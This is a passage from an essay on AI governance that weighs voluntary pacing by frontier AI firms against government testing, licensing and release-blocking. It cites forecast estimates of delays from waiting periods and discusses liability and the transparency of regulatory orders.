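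Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, answers in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a firm leading a race to the top is also leading a race to superintelligence, and draws its rivals into both. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, so the world would still be in danger if everybody matched them. A firm could also set a good example from second place, which Amodei accepts would work, though less powerfully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had also conceded that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

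Firms know their models best. They have the weights, the training records and the engineers, while government agencies struggle to hire such people. An agency without its own experts has to trust someone else's, as NIST did when it accepted the NSA's random-number generator. Embedded evaluators weaken the argument for letting firms decide, because they would see what employees see. They could report that a firm's precautions are poor, but nothing in Amodei's or Altman's promise lets them stop a release. They therefore have less power than a single area director at the IETF, whose "Discuss" holds up a document.

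It is harder to judge whether the market rewards restraint. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the firm's shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened after it announced the pause. Investors may have liked the caution, or they may equally have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which Anthropic did not confirm. The firm had been listed for eleven days, and one morning's prices are weak evidence of what shareholders would think of a year-long pause.

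Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, tries to estimate what the voluntary measures achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model simulates how fast AI takes over AI research. These are its median estimates of how much each measure would delay later milestones:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
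| A 14-day waiting period after each advance | About 2 weeks before AI can do all AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying a training run achieves so little in this model because the firm's research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects that the first figure is slightly too low and stresses that all the figures are uncertain. The estimates also assume that the leading firms would apply the waiting periods throughout, but one firm's experiment does not ensure this. They do not cover the pause in releases, which is meant to prevent misuse by customers.

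Amodei also opposes leaving the decision to firms. He asks Congress to require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and to let the government block commercial releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland would rather pause research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China would allow.

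Having to pay for the harm it causes gives a firm a reason to be careful, so some people would rely on the courts. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep that liability but think it isn't enough. A firm can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the firm is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters firms least from the most harmful outcomes.

The most practical objection to government control is that the order of 12 June cut off customers worldwide, with little documentation, over a flaw the firm thought trivial. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland replies that contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of measuring these risks is so poor, and that a government is still better placed to make them than a company weighing its own profits against public safety. That seems right, but it doesn't justify secrecy.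 The aviation regulators who grounded Boeing's 737 MAX published the changes they required before it could fly again. A government that blocks a model could also publish the changes it requires, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.
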